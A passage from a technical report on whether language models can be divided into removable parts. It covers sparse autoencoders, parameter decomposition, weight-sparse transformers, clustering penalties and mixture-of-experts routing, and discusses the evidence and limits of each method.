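For 10,000 features, this is 0.0009 with 1,000 dimensions and 0.0001 with 5,000. It reaches zero only with 10,000 dimensions, when every feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others. Nobody knows how many features a language model could usefully represent, so it is hard to say how wide a real model would need to be. A wider model may also represent rare features that a narrower one would ignore.

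Even a network with enough dimensions for all its features could still spread each one over many neurons. Five directions at right angles to each other can be rotated together in a five-dimensional space, and without a privileged basis, training does not favor the rotation that lines them up with individual neurons. Locatello and colleagues' theorem also applies to networks of any size.

Incidental polysemanticity decreases with width, but slowly. By the formula for random collisions, a network with n features needs about n²/2 neurons to keep the expected number of feature pairs sharing a neuron below one. For 10,000 features, that is 50 million neurons, or 5,000 per feature.

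Extra width reduces the pressure for tasks to share features, but the network still benefits from learning a common routine from all the available examples. If it learns separate copies instead, each task becomes easier to extract, though the network needs more weights and may generalise worse. Extra width would not by itself repair a fractured representation, and it could make it easier for the network to learn the same thing several times.

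## Finding separate parts that do not line up with neurons

A network's features can spread over all its neurons and still belong to mechanisms that an engineer could remove one at a time, as in the toy network with two rotated hidden units. We could work out which direction to remove there because we built the network. In a trained language model, researchers have to search for such directions. They first searched the activations and, more recently, the weights.

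### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. It learns from many examples of the activations x at one place in the model. For each example it calculates a strength zⱼ for every feature j, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j and b is a constant. Training minimises

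|x − x̂|² + λ·Σ|zⱼ|

The squared error penalises poor reconstruction, the sum of strengths penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The list of features is usually 16 to 64 times as long as the list of activations, which leaves room for features in superposition.

Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a small transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They found features for DNA sequences and legal language, among others, and most of the features were spread over many neurons. This was early evidence that a network can have orderly parts that do not line up with its neurons. Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models, including GPT-4, and have become less sure that the features are part of the model itself.

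An autoencoder given a longer list of features to fill may replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, such as separate features for commas in contracts and commas in computer code. Because of this feature splitting, the number of features depends on the length of the list as well as on the model. The features also depend on the autoencoder's starting weights. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features reappear when the same autoencoder is trained again from a different random start.

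In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right features when the true features are known. They built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, about 20 of which were present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

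They also trained autoencoders on real language models with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These scored about as well as normal autoencoders on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features were and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. One of the restrictions was fairly loose. It kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, which still allows a component of up to 0.6 along a perpendicular direction that training favours. The results therefore give more reason to doubt the tests than to doubt the features.

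Even with a perfect list of features, an engineer would not know which parts of the network to delete. An autoencoder describes activations, which are the results of the model's computations. Removing a feature's direction at one layer leaves in place the weights that computed the feature.

### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights themselves. The weights between two layers form a matrix W, which turns a list of inputs x into a list of outputs Wx. The method writes this matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

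W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + a small remainder

Each piece is a rank-one matrix built from two lists of numbers, u and v. It calculates v · x, which measures how much of the direction v is in the input x, and adds that multiple of u to the output. There can be more pieces than the original matrix has rows or columns, so the pieces can also act on features in superposition.

In the rotated toy network, the hidden units carry (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. With a semicolon marking a new row, the input weights divide as follows:

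(1/√2)[1 1; 1 −1] = (1/√2)[1; 1][1 0] + (1/√2)[1; −1][0 1]

One piece reads x₁ and writes it to both hidden units, and the other reads x₂ and writes it to both with opposite signs. If we delete the piece that reads x₂, both units carry x₁/√2, so output A is still exactly x₁ and output B is zero. So each piece serves only one task, even though it uses both hidden units.

We can also divide the same matrix by neuron, with one piece for each row. Those pieces also add up exactly to the matrix, so we can't use the sum to decide which division describes it better. However, dividing by input needs fewer pieces at a time. When x₂ is zero, as a rare feature usually is, its piece contributes nothing, while both neurons remain active.

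The earliest version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), made every piece as large as the whole network, so 10,000 pieces of a network with 67 million weights would take up 670 billion numbers. It also used slopes to estimate which pieces mattered, and researchers had to choose in advance how many pieces each input should use. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the rank-one pieces. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 weights, but a rank-one piece of it needs only 1,536 numbers. This version recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks, including some on which the earlier version failed.

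### Deciding which pieces an input needs

*Paper Summary*, an explainer from Goodfire, the interpretability company that developed much of this work, gives the example of a language model that stores the facts that Paris is the capital of France and that the sky is blue. On a prompt that needs neither fact, removing the weights for both should not change the output. The method trains a second network to predict the causal importance g of every piece at every token. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay, and one with an importance of 0 should be removable.

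To check these predictions, training multiplies each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can take any value, so the piece may be fully present, partly present or absent. Training requires the masked model to give nearly the same output as the original and also penalises high importance, which pushes the second network to mark as many pieces as possible as removable.

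The 2025 version picks r at random. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added a search for the values of r that increase the error most, and called the result adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. The search can follow the slope of the error towards the worst combination of thousands of pieces, which random masks rarely find.

Unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination, because testing only their joint removal can miss large effects that cancel. Suppose a weight of 3 is divided into pieces of 3, 5 and −5. Removing the last two together changes nothing, but removing only the −5 turns the weight into 8.

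Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example. Suppose a decomposition had a separate piece for each training example, with weights chosen to produce the right output for that example, and marked that piece as unimportant on all other examples. One final piece would make all the pieces add up to the model's weights. With only the important piece switched on, this decomposition would reproduce the model's output on every training example, but it would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works. It fails as soon as pieces for other examples are partly switched on.

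The requirement also matters for making a specialised model. If one set of pieces is enough for one line of Python and another set is enough for a second line, the two sets together should still work on both lines. An engineer could then collect the pieces needed across many Python files and expect them to work together. The engineer couldn't expect this if each set worked only when all the other pieces were off.

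Training also discourages pieces that combine unrelated jobs. A single piece can serve one mechanism when v · x is positive and another when it is negative, and Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions. They added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a piece is needed. Leaving out a constant factor, a piece needed fully at 100 tokens has a penalty of 100 × log₂(101), or about 666. Splitting it into two pieces, each needed at 50 different tokens, lowers the total penalty to about 567.

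### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 weight matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, but not the matrices that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 ended up in use. On average, the model needed 205 of those 9,972 pieces at each token, or about 2%.

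The number of pieces in use seems to depend more on the model than on the researchers' settings. When they repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many pieces available, it used 6,500 to 7,000 each time, under a slightly different way of counting. They compared this with transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a block's output from its input, where the number of features used grew almost in proportion to the number available. This is good evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting, at least in a small model.

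VPD also reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did for a given number of active parts, when each method used its standard objective. That advantage disappeared when their training objectives matched, although VPD performed better on tests that differed from its training.

Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. Some respond to "and", "or" and "but", others to words about time, and several to the opening characters of emoticons. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the direction that one emoticon piece writes, so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces, with an "o". The edit worked without any training, though they had picked a favourable case. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

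### Computation spread across attention heads

Each attention head compares a list of numbers from the current token, called a query, with a list from each earlier token, called a key. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head takes from that token. Researchers usually study heads one at a time, but the query weights for all the heads in a layer form a single matrix, as do the key weights, so a piece of either matrix can span several heads.

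In layer 1, which has six heads, VPD found 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use, and none was confined to one head. This alone is weak evidence that the heads share work, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. Rank-one pieces span the whole matrix unless training shrinks some of their entries, and the training objective has no term that rewards keeping a piece within one head.

Removing pieces gives stronger evidence. Many language models have a "previous token head", which mostly attends to the token just before the current one. In this model, head 1 of layer 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but other heads in the layer partly share this behaviour. One query piece and one key piece seem to produce it in all of them. The query piece is needed at 96.7% of tokens and the key piece at 99.8%. Removing that query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every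 head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

The heads may share this behaviour because together they can carry more information about the previous token than one head could. They seem to read mostly different parts of the residual stream, but the evidence for this is weak, because the differences were close to what you would expect from random matrices.

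Some behaviours are concentrated in fewer heads. Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matches keys from "it" and "there" earlier in the text. Most of its weight is in head 3, with some in head 5 and very little elsewhere. Deleting head 3 would disrupt this behaviour, but it would also remove whatever else that head does, including its part in behaviours that are spread across several heads.

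### How much the pieces leave out

The pieces do not fully account for the model. The model's loss on new text was 2.71 nats per token. With all the pieces switched on but not the remainder, the loss was 2.72. It rose to 2.84 with random masks, and to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance, when only the pieces marked as important stayed on.

Bushnaq and colleagues also convert each loss into the share of its training the original model needed to predict text equally well. The share was 27% with random masks and between 8% and 12% with stricter ones. These figures look worse than the losses because most of the improvement comes early in training, but they show that the pieces treated as unneeded together contribute a good deal.

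The decomposition also fails when the search for damaging masks runs longer, because some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces can ruin the output completely. KL divergence measures the damage, and is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160.

It is unclear how much this matters. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a strong enough search could combine many tiny amounts of interference from unused mechanisms and so break even a decomposition that most people would accept. They suggest requiring robustness only to cuts that someone might actually make. This is reasonable, but the standard then depends on the purpose. A single planned cut needs much less robustness than a library of pieces that customers can combine freely.

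Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, give a reason to doubt that VPD will work as well in larger models. They applied it to one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. A language model was then given four texts on which one piece was active and one text on which a different piece was active, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing. It was right 62% of the time with pieces from their own method, which ties each piece to a feature of the activations.

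The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to VPD, since Cao and colleagues ran their rival's method on a single matrix, and VPD's pieces had done well on a similar test in the small model. They argue that the final output gives too weak a signal about a matrix deep inside a large model, and VPD improved when they also trained it to reproduce the matrix's own output. Their own method scaled to single matrices in models with up to 8 billion parameters. However, it leaves out the training that makes pieces removable in any combination, which had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Without that training, their pieces may not be safer to delete, even if they are easier to understand.

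*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists a more basic assumption, that mechanisms add up in the weights, as an open question. If training doesn't store two mechanisms as a simple sum, no way of splitting the weights into pieces will separate them cleanly.

### Whether published sub-networks are faithful

Many studies find the part of a network responsible for a behaviour by switching off as much of the network as possible while keeping the behaviour. Csordás and colleagues, for example, trained masks to do this. Bushnaq and colleagues also use their results to argue that this procedure can find a sub-network that produces the right answer but does not describe how the full network produces it.

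Their main example is the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Only six pieces were needed to predict "her", and switching off the rest raised the probability to 0.895. Four of the six carry information about the princess's gender forward to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb. When an adversarial search could switch the other pieces partly back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Keeping the answer stable under such a search took 150 pieces, and even then the probability fell to 0.443.

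This does not prove that the 150 pieces are the true mechanism and the six are not. The search can put the network into states that never occur in normal use, and a longer search breaks the whole decomposition. Small sub-networks also give the right word a higher probability than the full model does, which Bushnaq and colleagues treat as a warning sign. But the 150-piece version gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when the other pieces are simply turned off. Both versions were trained to give "her" a high probability rather than to match the model's own probabilities.

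A second example is more convincing because it includes a deletion in the original model. Given "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Deleting the relevant attention output pieces in layer 1 reduces this to 0.015, so the model depends on them. In a sub-network of 158 pieces with everything else off, deleting the same pieces left the probability at about 1.000. Under the adversarial test it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the original model, which shows that switching everything else off had hidden the dependence.

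The criticism is therefore a fair warning, but three prompts in one small model cannot show how many published sub-networks are wrong. A mask trained on a whole task is less likely to overfit to a single sentence, and Csordás and colleagues also tested the inverted mask. Still, they found duplicate sub-networks, which supports part of the criticism because their masks had missed other weights that could do the same job.

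*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing a few of the examples used to find a sub-network with equivalent ones can change the result unpredictably. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that a sub-network that matches the full model on a set of inputs may stop matching it when those inputs change slightly. Both papers propose methods with mathematical guarantees against these failures.

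A sub-network does not have to be faithful in this sense to be worth extracting. The six pieces also predicted "her" in "The lady lost her crown", and a small model that gives the right answers is useful even if the large one works differently. Faithfulness matters more for removal, because deleting only those six pieces might leave others that contribute to the prediction.

### From pieces to a smaller model

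Each piece spans a whole matrix, so removing one does not remove a row or a column. Removing pieces saves space only if the remaining pieces are stored separately. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, storing k pieces takes k(m + n) numbers instead of mn. This saves space in a 768 × 768 attention matrix if fewer than 384 pieces remain, and in the larger 768 × 3,072 matrices of the neuron blocks if at most 614 remain.

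Some of the model is already below these limits. The four attention matrices in layer 1 use 386 pieces in total, which would take about a quarter of the storage of the original matrices. Storing all 9,972 pieces would take between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many belong to the larger matrices, compared with 28 million for the original weights. The decomposition by itself may therefore save no storage, and a useful reduction would depend on how many pieces are unnecessary for a given skill.

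This is harder than the figure of 205 pieces per token suggests, because different tokens need different pieces. A Python model would have to keep every piece that any line of Python needs, including those for previous-token attention, which almost all text needs. It could instead choose pieces at each token, but the network that predicts their importance has about 540 million weights, going by its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the language model has.

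Another obstacle is that the smaller model still has to run all 3,072 neurons in a block, even if only a few pieces remain. A piece that writes to the block generally writes to every neuron in it, and each neuron then applies its own non-linear function. Ordinary pruning does make the network narrower, but it damages mechanisms that share neurons. An engineer could perhaps isolate a skill by its pieces and then distil the result into a narrower network.

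Experiments so far have mostly tried to remove something from a model rather than keep only one skill. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, decomposed GPT-2-small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active pieces. Suppressing one or two of them made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete, with little effect on the other. But the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had removed only one way of recalling the fact.

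A hackathon project at Goodfire, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, tried to remove German from the 67-million-parameter model. Rescaling a single piece in the last layer raised the loss on German to about 10.8 nats, the same as guessing at random among all the tokens, while the loss on English rose by less than 0.1. The method needed about four tokens of German text, whereas a standard way to fine-tune, training small additions to the weights, needed 32. The write-up notes that this comparison leaves out the German text already used for the decomposition.

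The edit also left French and Spanish almost untouched, although nothing in the training protected them. But it damaged Italian, and a closer look showed that the piece was not purely German. An earlier attempt with 16 pieces had often harmed all three languages, because most of those pieces concerned foreign text in general. The labels on the pieces made it possible to spot and fix this problem.

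This is the best evidence that a piece can control one skill with few side effects, but it doesn't show that the skill is gone. The most effective edit reversed the piece's sign instead of deleting it, so the piece now hinders the model on German text. The model's other weights for German are all still there, and anyone can recover the skill by restoring that one number.

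## Training with sparse weights or clustering penalties

Decomposition methods search for separate parts in a trained network. Researchers have also tried to train networks whose parts are separate from the start and match components that an engineer can delete. They usually limit the connections between neurons, which penalizes mixing two tasks.

### Evolution with costly connections

The idea comes partly from biology. Kashtan and Alon (2005) found that simulated networks evolved modules when the goal kept changing but always combined the same subproblems, and did not when the goal was fixed. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, pointed out that nobody knew how often natural environments change in this way. They tested a simpler explanation, that modules evolve because connections take resources to build and maintain.

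The networks received eight pixels and had to report whether the left and right halves both contained an object. In each generation, a program copied the better networks with random mutations. Some runs selected only for correct answers, while others also favoured short connections. After 25,000 generations, the networks with a connection cost had a modularity score (Q) of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for the others. The left and right pixels belonged to separate modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it.

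The typical network that evolved with a penalty on connections made no mistakes, while the typical network that evolved without it was right 98% of the time. When the goal changed to detecting an object in either half, networks that had evolved with the penalty typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. Clune and colleagues also found perfect networks at many levels of modularity, which helps to explain why selection for correct answers alone did not produce modules.

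This task was a favourable case because its two subproblems used different pixels, whereas most tasks in a language model start from the same kind of input. The penalty also made networks more modular on a task that needed all eight pixels together and had no separate subproblems, so modular wiring is weak evidence that a network has separate tasks to divide.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

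The toy network with two rotated hidden units shows how limiting connections could work in ordinary training. The version with one task per neuron needs four nonzero weights, two into the hidden layer and two out of it. The rotated version needs eight, so a limit of four would rule it out.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers with a limit on the number of nonzero weights. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. They started with dense matrices, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, and tightened the limit over the first half of training. The sparsest models ended with only about 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each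 point to be nonzero.

Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, so spreading a feature over many dimensions used up scarce weights. The model kept one simple dense part, a table that adjusted the prediction according to the latest token, so that the sparse weights did not have to store common pairs of tokens.

### A circuit for closing a string

The models learned to predict Python code. To look for circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to choose between ".add" and "+=" based on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

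For each task, they trained a mask on the frozen model, as Csordás and colleagues had done, but with a switch for every node instead of every weight. A node is a neuron, a single channel of an attention head's query, key or value, or a place where a layer reads or writes one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. A node that was switched off was fixed at its average activation over the training data. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

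The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first block of neurons, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark, so it detects the start of a string. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive result favours a double closing mark, and a negative result favours a single one.

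The two neurons and the attention channels they feed have 41 edges in all, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 connect the same components to the rest of the model, so deleting them might also affect other tasks. Only some of the circuit's nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data.

Components in the more complex circuits had more connections to the rest of the network. One of these circuits determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and comparing the average with a threshold. Its six main channels have 283 connections outside the circuit. The researchers predicted from this mechanism that the model would treat a long nested list as a flat one, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense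 models of similar ability.

### Fewer edges or fewer nodes

The sparse model's circuits had, on average across the tasks, about a sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a similar loss on Python code. But a sparse model has few edges between any set of nodes, so its circuits could have far fewer edges without using fewer neurons.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this pattern in an image classifier pruned after training. Removing 70% of the weights doubled the gap between the network's clustering score and that of its shuffled copies, from 0.27 to 0.54, and removing 90% raised it to 1.03. The circuits for recognising single classes had about 3 times fewer weights at 70% pruning and 9 times fewer at 90%, but they used 15.8% of the nodes, compared with 15.0% before pruning. The circuits for different classes were also no more separate than before.

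Zhang suggests that a network trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) provides some support for this. It repeats the OpenAI experiment on small models trained on children's stories, but counts nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of the three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. The benefit of sparse training is therefore not just a side effect of counting edges, but it varies between tasks.

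### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits were both sufficient and necessary. A circuit still did its task when they fixed every other node at its average value, and the full model did much worse on the task when they ablated only the circuit. These results are stronger evidence than a small circuit alone, because the second test rules out a spare copy elsewhere in the model that works just as well.

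But this kind of search can also produce a circuit that works differently from the full model, as Bushnaq and colleagues argued. Drori tested this with a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. The model had not learned the nonsense task, so the circuit found by the search must have combined parts that normally do other things.

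In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. The examples for training the masks always named one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. Drori trained 100 masks with different random seeds, and 77 reached the required loss. When both people had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, while the full model gave it an average probability of 0.81.

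Drori set ablated nodes to zero rather than to their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Small circuits were also helped by a step that rescales the residual stream before each layer. With most nodes off, this step amplified the few that remained. Preventing this led to much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model and worse in another. As Drori points out, these results reveal a weakness in the pruning method rather than in sparse training. They also suggest that a small network extracted for one skill may work on the examples used to extract it but fail on slightly different ones.

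Researchers can study sparse models without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted single weights between neurons and the residual stream and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, such as after verbs of speaking. A rule passed only if it applied to at most half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

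On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% of those in one of Drori's sparse models reliably passed, compared with 1.5% for a dense version of Drori's model and 0.4% for Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training makes more weights understandable on their own, but even in sparse models, most nonzero weights lack a simple rule that would help an engineer predict the effect of deleting them.

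### The cost of sparse weights

In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the model wider without adding nonzero weights. This spread the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron had fewer on average, and the connections could be arranged in more ways during training.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, because current chips are fastest at multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else, including scattered weights. The researchers expect better software to narrow the gap, but they do not think sparse models can ever match the efficiency of dense ones. In *The difference between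 activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra computation "a terrible cost" for a simple way to ensure a model has no interference weights.

The researchers also could not keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this limit and the cost of training as unsolved problems. The largest models have many thousands of times as many weights, so nobody can yet train a sparse model of comparable ability.

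### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one to learn about dense models without replacing them. A pair of simple maps, called a bridge, translates activations between the two models before every attention block and every block of neurons. Training rewards accurate translation and also requires that a computation can start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same predictions.

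The researchers then changed a node in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the matching change in the dense one. In a test with a four-layer dense model, they changed the sparse model's node for the type of quotation mark so that a double-quoted string looked single-quoted. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", as if the line had said "while True", but the effect was weaker.

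These edits show that the two models represent some features in corresponding ways, but they do not divide the dense model's weights into circuits, so an engineer who deletes a circuit from the sparse model still does not know which weights to delete from the dense one.

### Making a dense model sparse afterwards

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to obtain sparse connections from a dense model that already exists. They replace each weight matrix W with the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

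W ≈ AB

Between A and B is a list of new units. Each unit reads a few of the inputs through A and writes to a few of the outputs through B. The method looks for the A and B that minimise the average of

|hW − hAB|²

over examples h of the matrix's usual inputs, subject to a limit on the total number of nonzero entries. It improves A while holding B fixed, then B while holding A fixed, and repeats.

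Each unit is a rank-one piece of the matrix, as in parameter decomposition, but it involves only a few neurons instead of all of them. Deleting most of the units might therefore leave some neurons with no connections, so an engineer could remove those neurons too. Yan and colleagues did not test this.

They tested single matrices in models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3.5-27B. On tasks such as choosing a pronoun, their circuits needed fewer edges than those from transcoders or from a version of Bushnaq and colleagues' VPD. Counting edges favours their method, because its units are designed to have few edges, but they report that their circuits needed fewer units as well.

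They also replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights in them. The errors added up across layers, and the loss was 3.90 nats per token. Further training of the nonzero weights reduced it to 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights needed 2.9 billion tokens to reach 3.45, compared with 21 million. The 21 million excludes the much larger amount of text that OpenAI had already used to train GPT-2, although anyone who already has a dense model doesn't need to repeat that training.

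For two of the four tasks, circuits from the two sparse models were about equally good. For the other two, ablating the circuits from the converted GPT-2 hurt performance, while ablating those from the model trained with sparse weights did almost no harm. This comparison may be unfair to sparse training, because Yan and colleagues left out the limit on activations that the OpenAI researchers had used. The new units are also not fully independent, because several can feed the same neuron, whose non-linear function mixes their effects. Removing one can therefore change what another does.

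### Rewarding separate clusters

A limit on the number of weights does not determine which neurons belong together. Filan and colleagues also tried adding their measure of clustering to the training objective, and made simple networks more clustered with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, instead assigned the neurons to equal groups before training and measured

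C = (sum of w² over weights inside a group) / (sum of w² over all weights)

Training then minimised the task loss minus λC, where λ sets the strength of the reward for clustering. With four groups, C is about 1/4 for random weights and 1 for completely separate groups. This objective weakens the links between groups but keeps the neurons, whereas group lasso shrinks whole neurons.

A small transformer with every matrix completely divided into clusters learned to add numbers on a circular scale, like hours on a clock. On CIFAR-10, single-class circuits averaged 61% more parameters in an ordinary network than in a clustered one. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia with its neurons in four groups.

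Golechha and colleagues tested for specialisation by leaving only one group on, then switching off only that group. In the February 2025 version of their paper, they reported that some groups were both sufficient and necessary for a class. For example, one group could recognise deer by itself, and the network could not recognise them without it. A later version, *Studying Cross-Cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, no longer supports the claim that clustering makes groups specialise. According to Zhang's summary, the clustered networks had smaller circuits, but their groups were no more specialised for particular classes.

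The GPT-2 results in the earlier version were also doubtful evidence of specialisation. The researchers counted how many of the four groups failed to predict a word when the other three were switched off. All four failed for about 30% of words in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the clustered model. The researchers took this to mean that the clustered model needed fewer groups for each word. But if only one group fails, each of the other three can predict the word by itself, which looks more like duplication than a division of labour.

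The training objective allows this because it only rewards weak links between groups, whether the groups divide the classes between them or each learns a little about every class. Béna and Goodman saw a similar effect in their two sub-networks, which specialised much less when both received the same pictures. Clune and colleagues' evolved networks could divide the work by input, since each subproblem had its own pixels. A language model receives Python and recipes through the same inputs, so something else would have to steer them to different groups.

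### From small circuits to a specialised model

The OpenAI circuits show that a few nodes can do a task when everything else is held constant. Gao and colleagues do not report how ablating those nodes affects the other 19 tasks, so it is unclear whether the tasks are separate. Two tasks could both have small circuits that use the same 12 nodes.

Closing a string correctly is one of many decisions involved in writing Python, and a specialised model would need the circuits for all of them. Measuring how the combined circuit grows as researchers add tasks would show how much these circuits share nodes. Training a sparse model on several kinds of text would also help, because the OpenAI models learned only Python and so cannot be used to test whether Python separates from anything else.

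Sparse models are still small and have few skills worth extracting, so even a perfectly divided one would be a poor source of specialists. Sparse weight decomposition may be more useful here because it starts with a capable model, but in models larger than GPT-2 Small it has so far replaced only one matrix at a time.

Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour in a frontier model, such as deception. This would take much less compute than copying the whole model. It might also produce something close to a specialist model, although they aim to understand the behaviour rather than extract it. The original model would keep all its abilities, so this approach would not help anyone who needs to remove a skill from it.

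## Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models avoid the slowness of sparse weights by skipping whole blocks of weights instead of individual ones. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token, so the chips still multiply dense matrices. Many of the largest language models now use this design. They look unusually modular because an engineer can delete a whole expert, but whether that removes a skill depends on what the experts have learned.

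### How the router chooses experts

In an ordinary transformer, each layer passes every token through the same block of neurons. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with n smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router. The router is a matrix R that turns a token's activations x into one score per expert. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

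p = softmax(Rx)

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and combines their outputs:

output = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

With four experts, k = 2 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the output is 0.5E₁(x) + 0.3E₂(x), and the other two experts do not run. Many models also have one or two shared experts, which run on every token and add their outputs to this sum. Shared experts are meant to hold common knowledge and let the others specialise.

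If the router favoured a few experts early in training, those experts would get most of the practice and the rest would be wasted. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing term to the loss:

n · Σ fᵢp̄ᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and p̄ᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. Suppose each token uses one of four experts. If the experts share the tokens and the probability equally, the term is 4 × 4 × (1/4)² = 1. If one expert gets every token with certainty, it is 4.

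Running a few experts at a time saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the others. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and 256 routed experts per layer, takes up about 750 gigabytes even in a compact number format. Someone who only wants help with mathematics still has to store the whole model. This memory requirement is the main practical reason for trying to delete experts.

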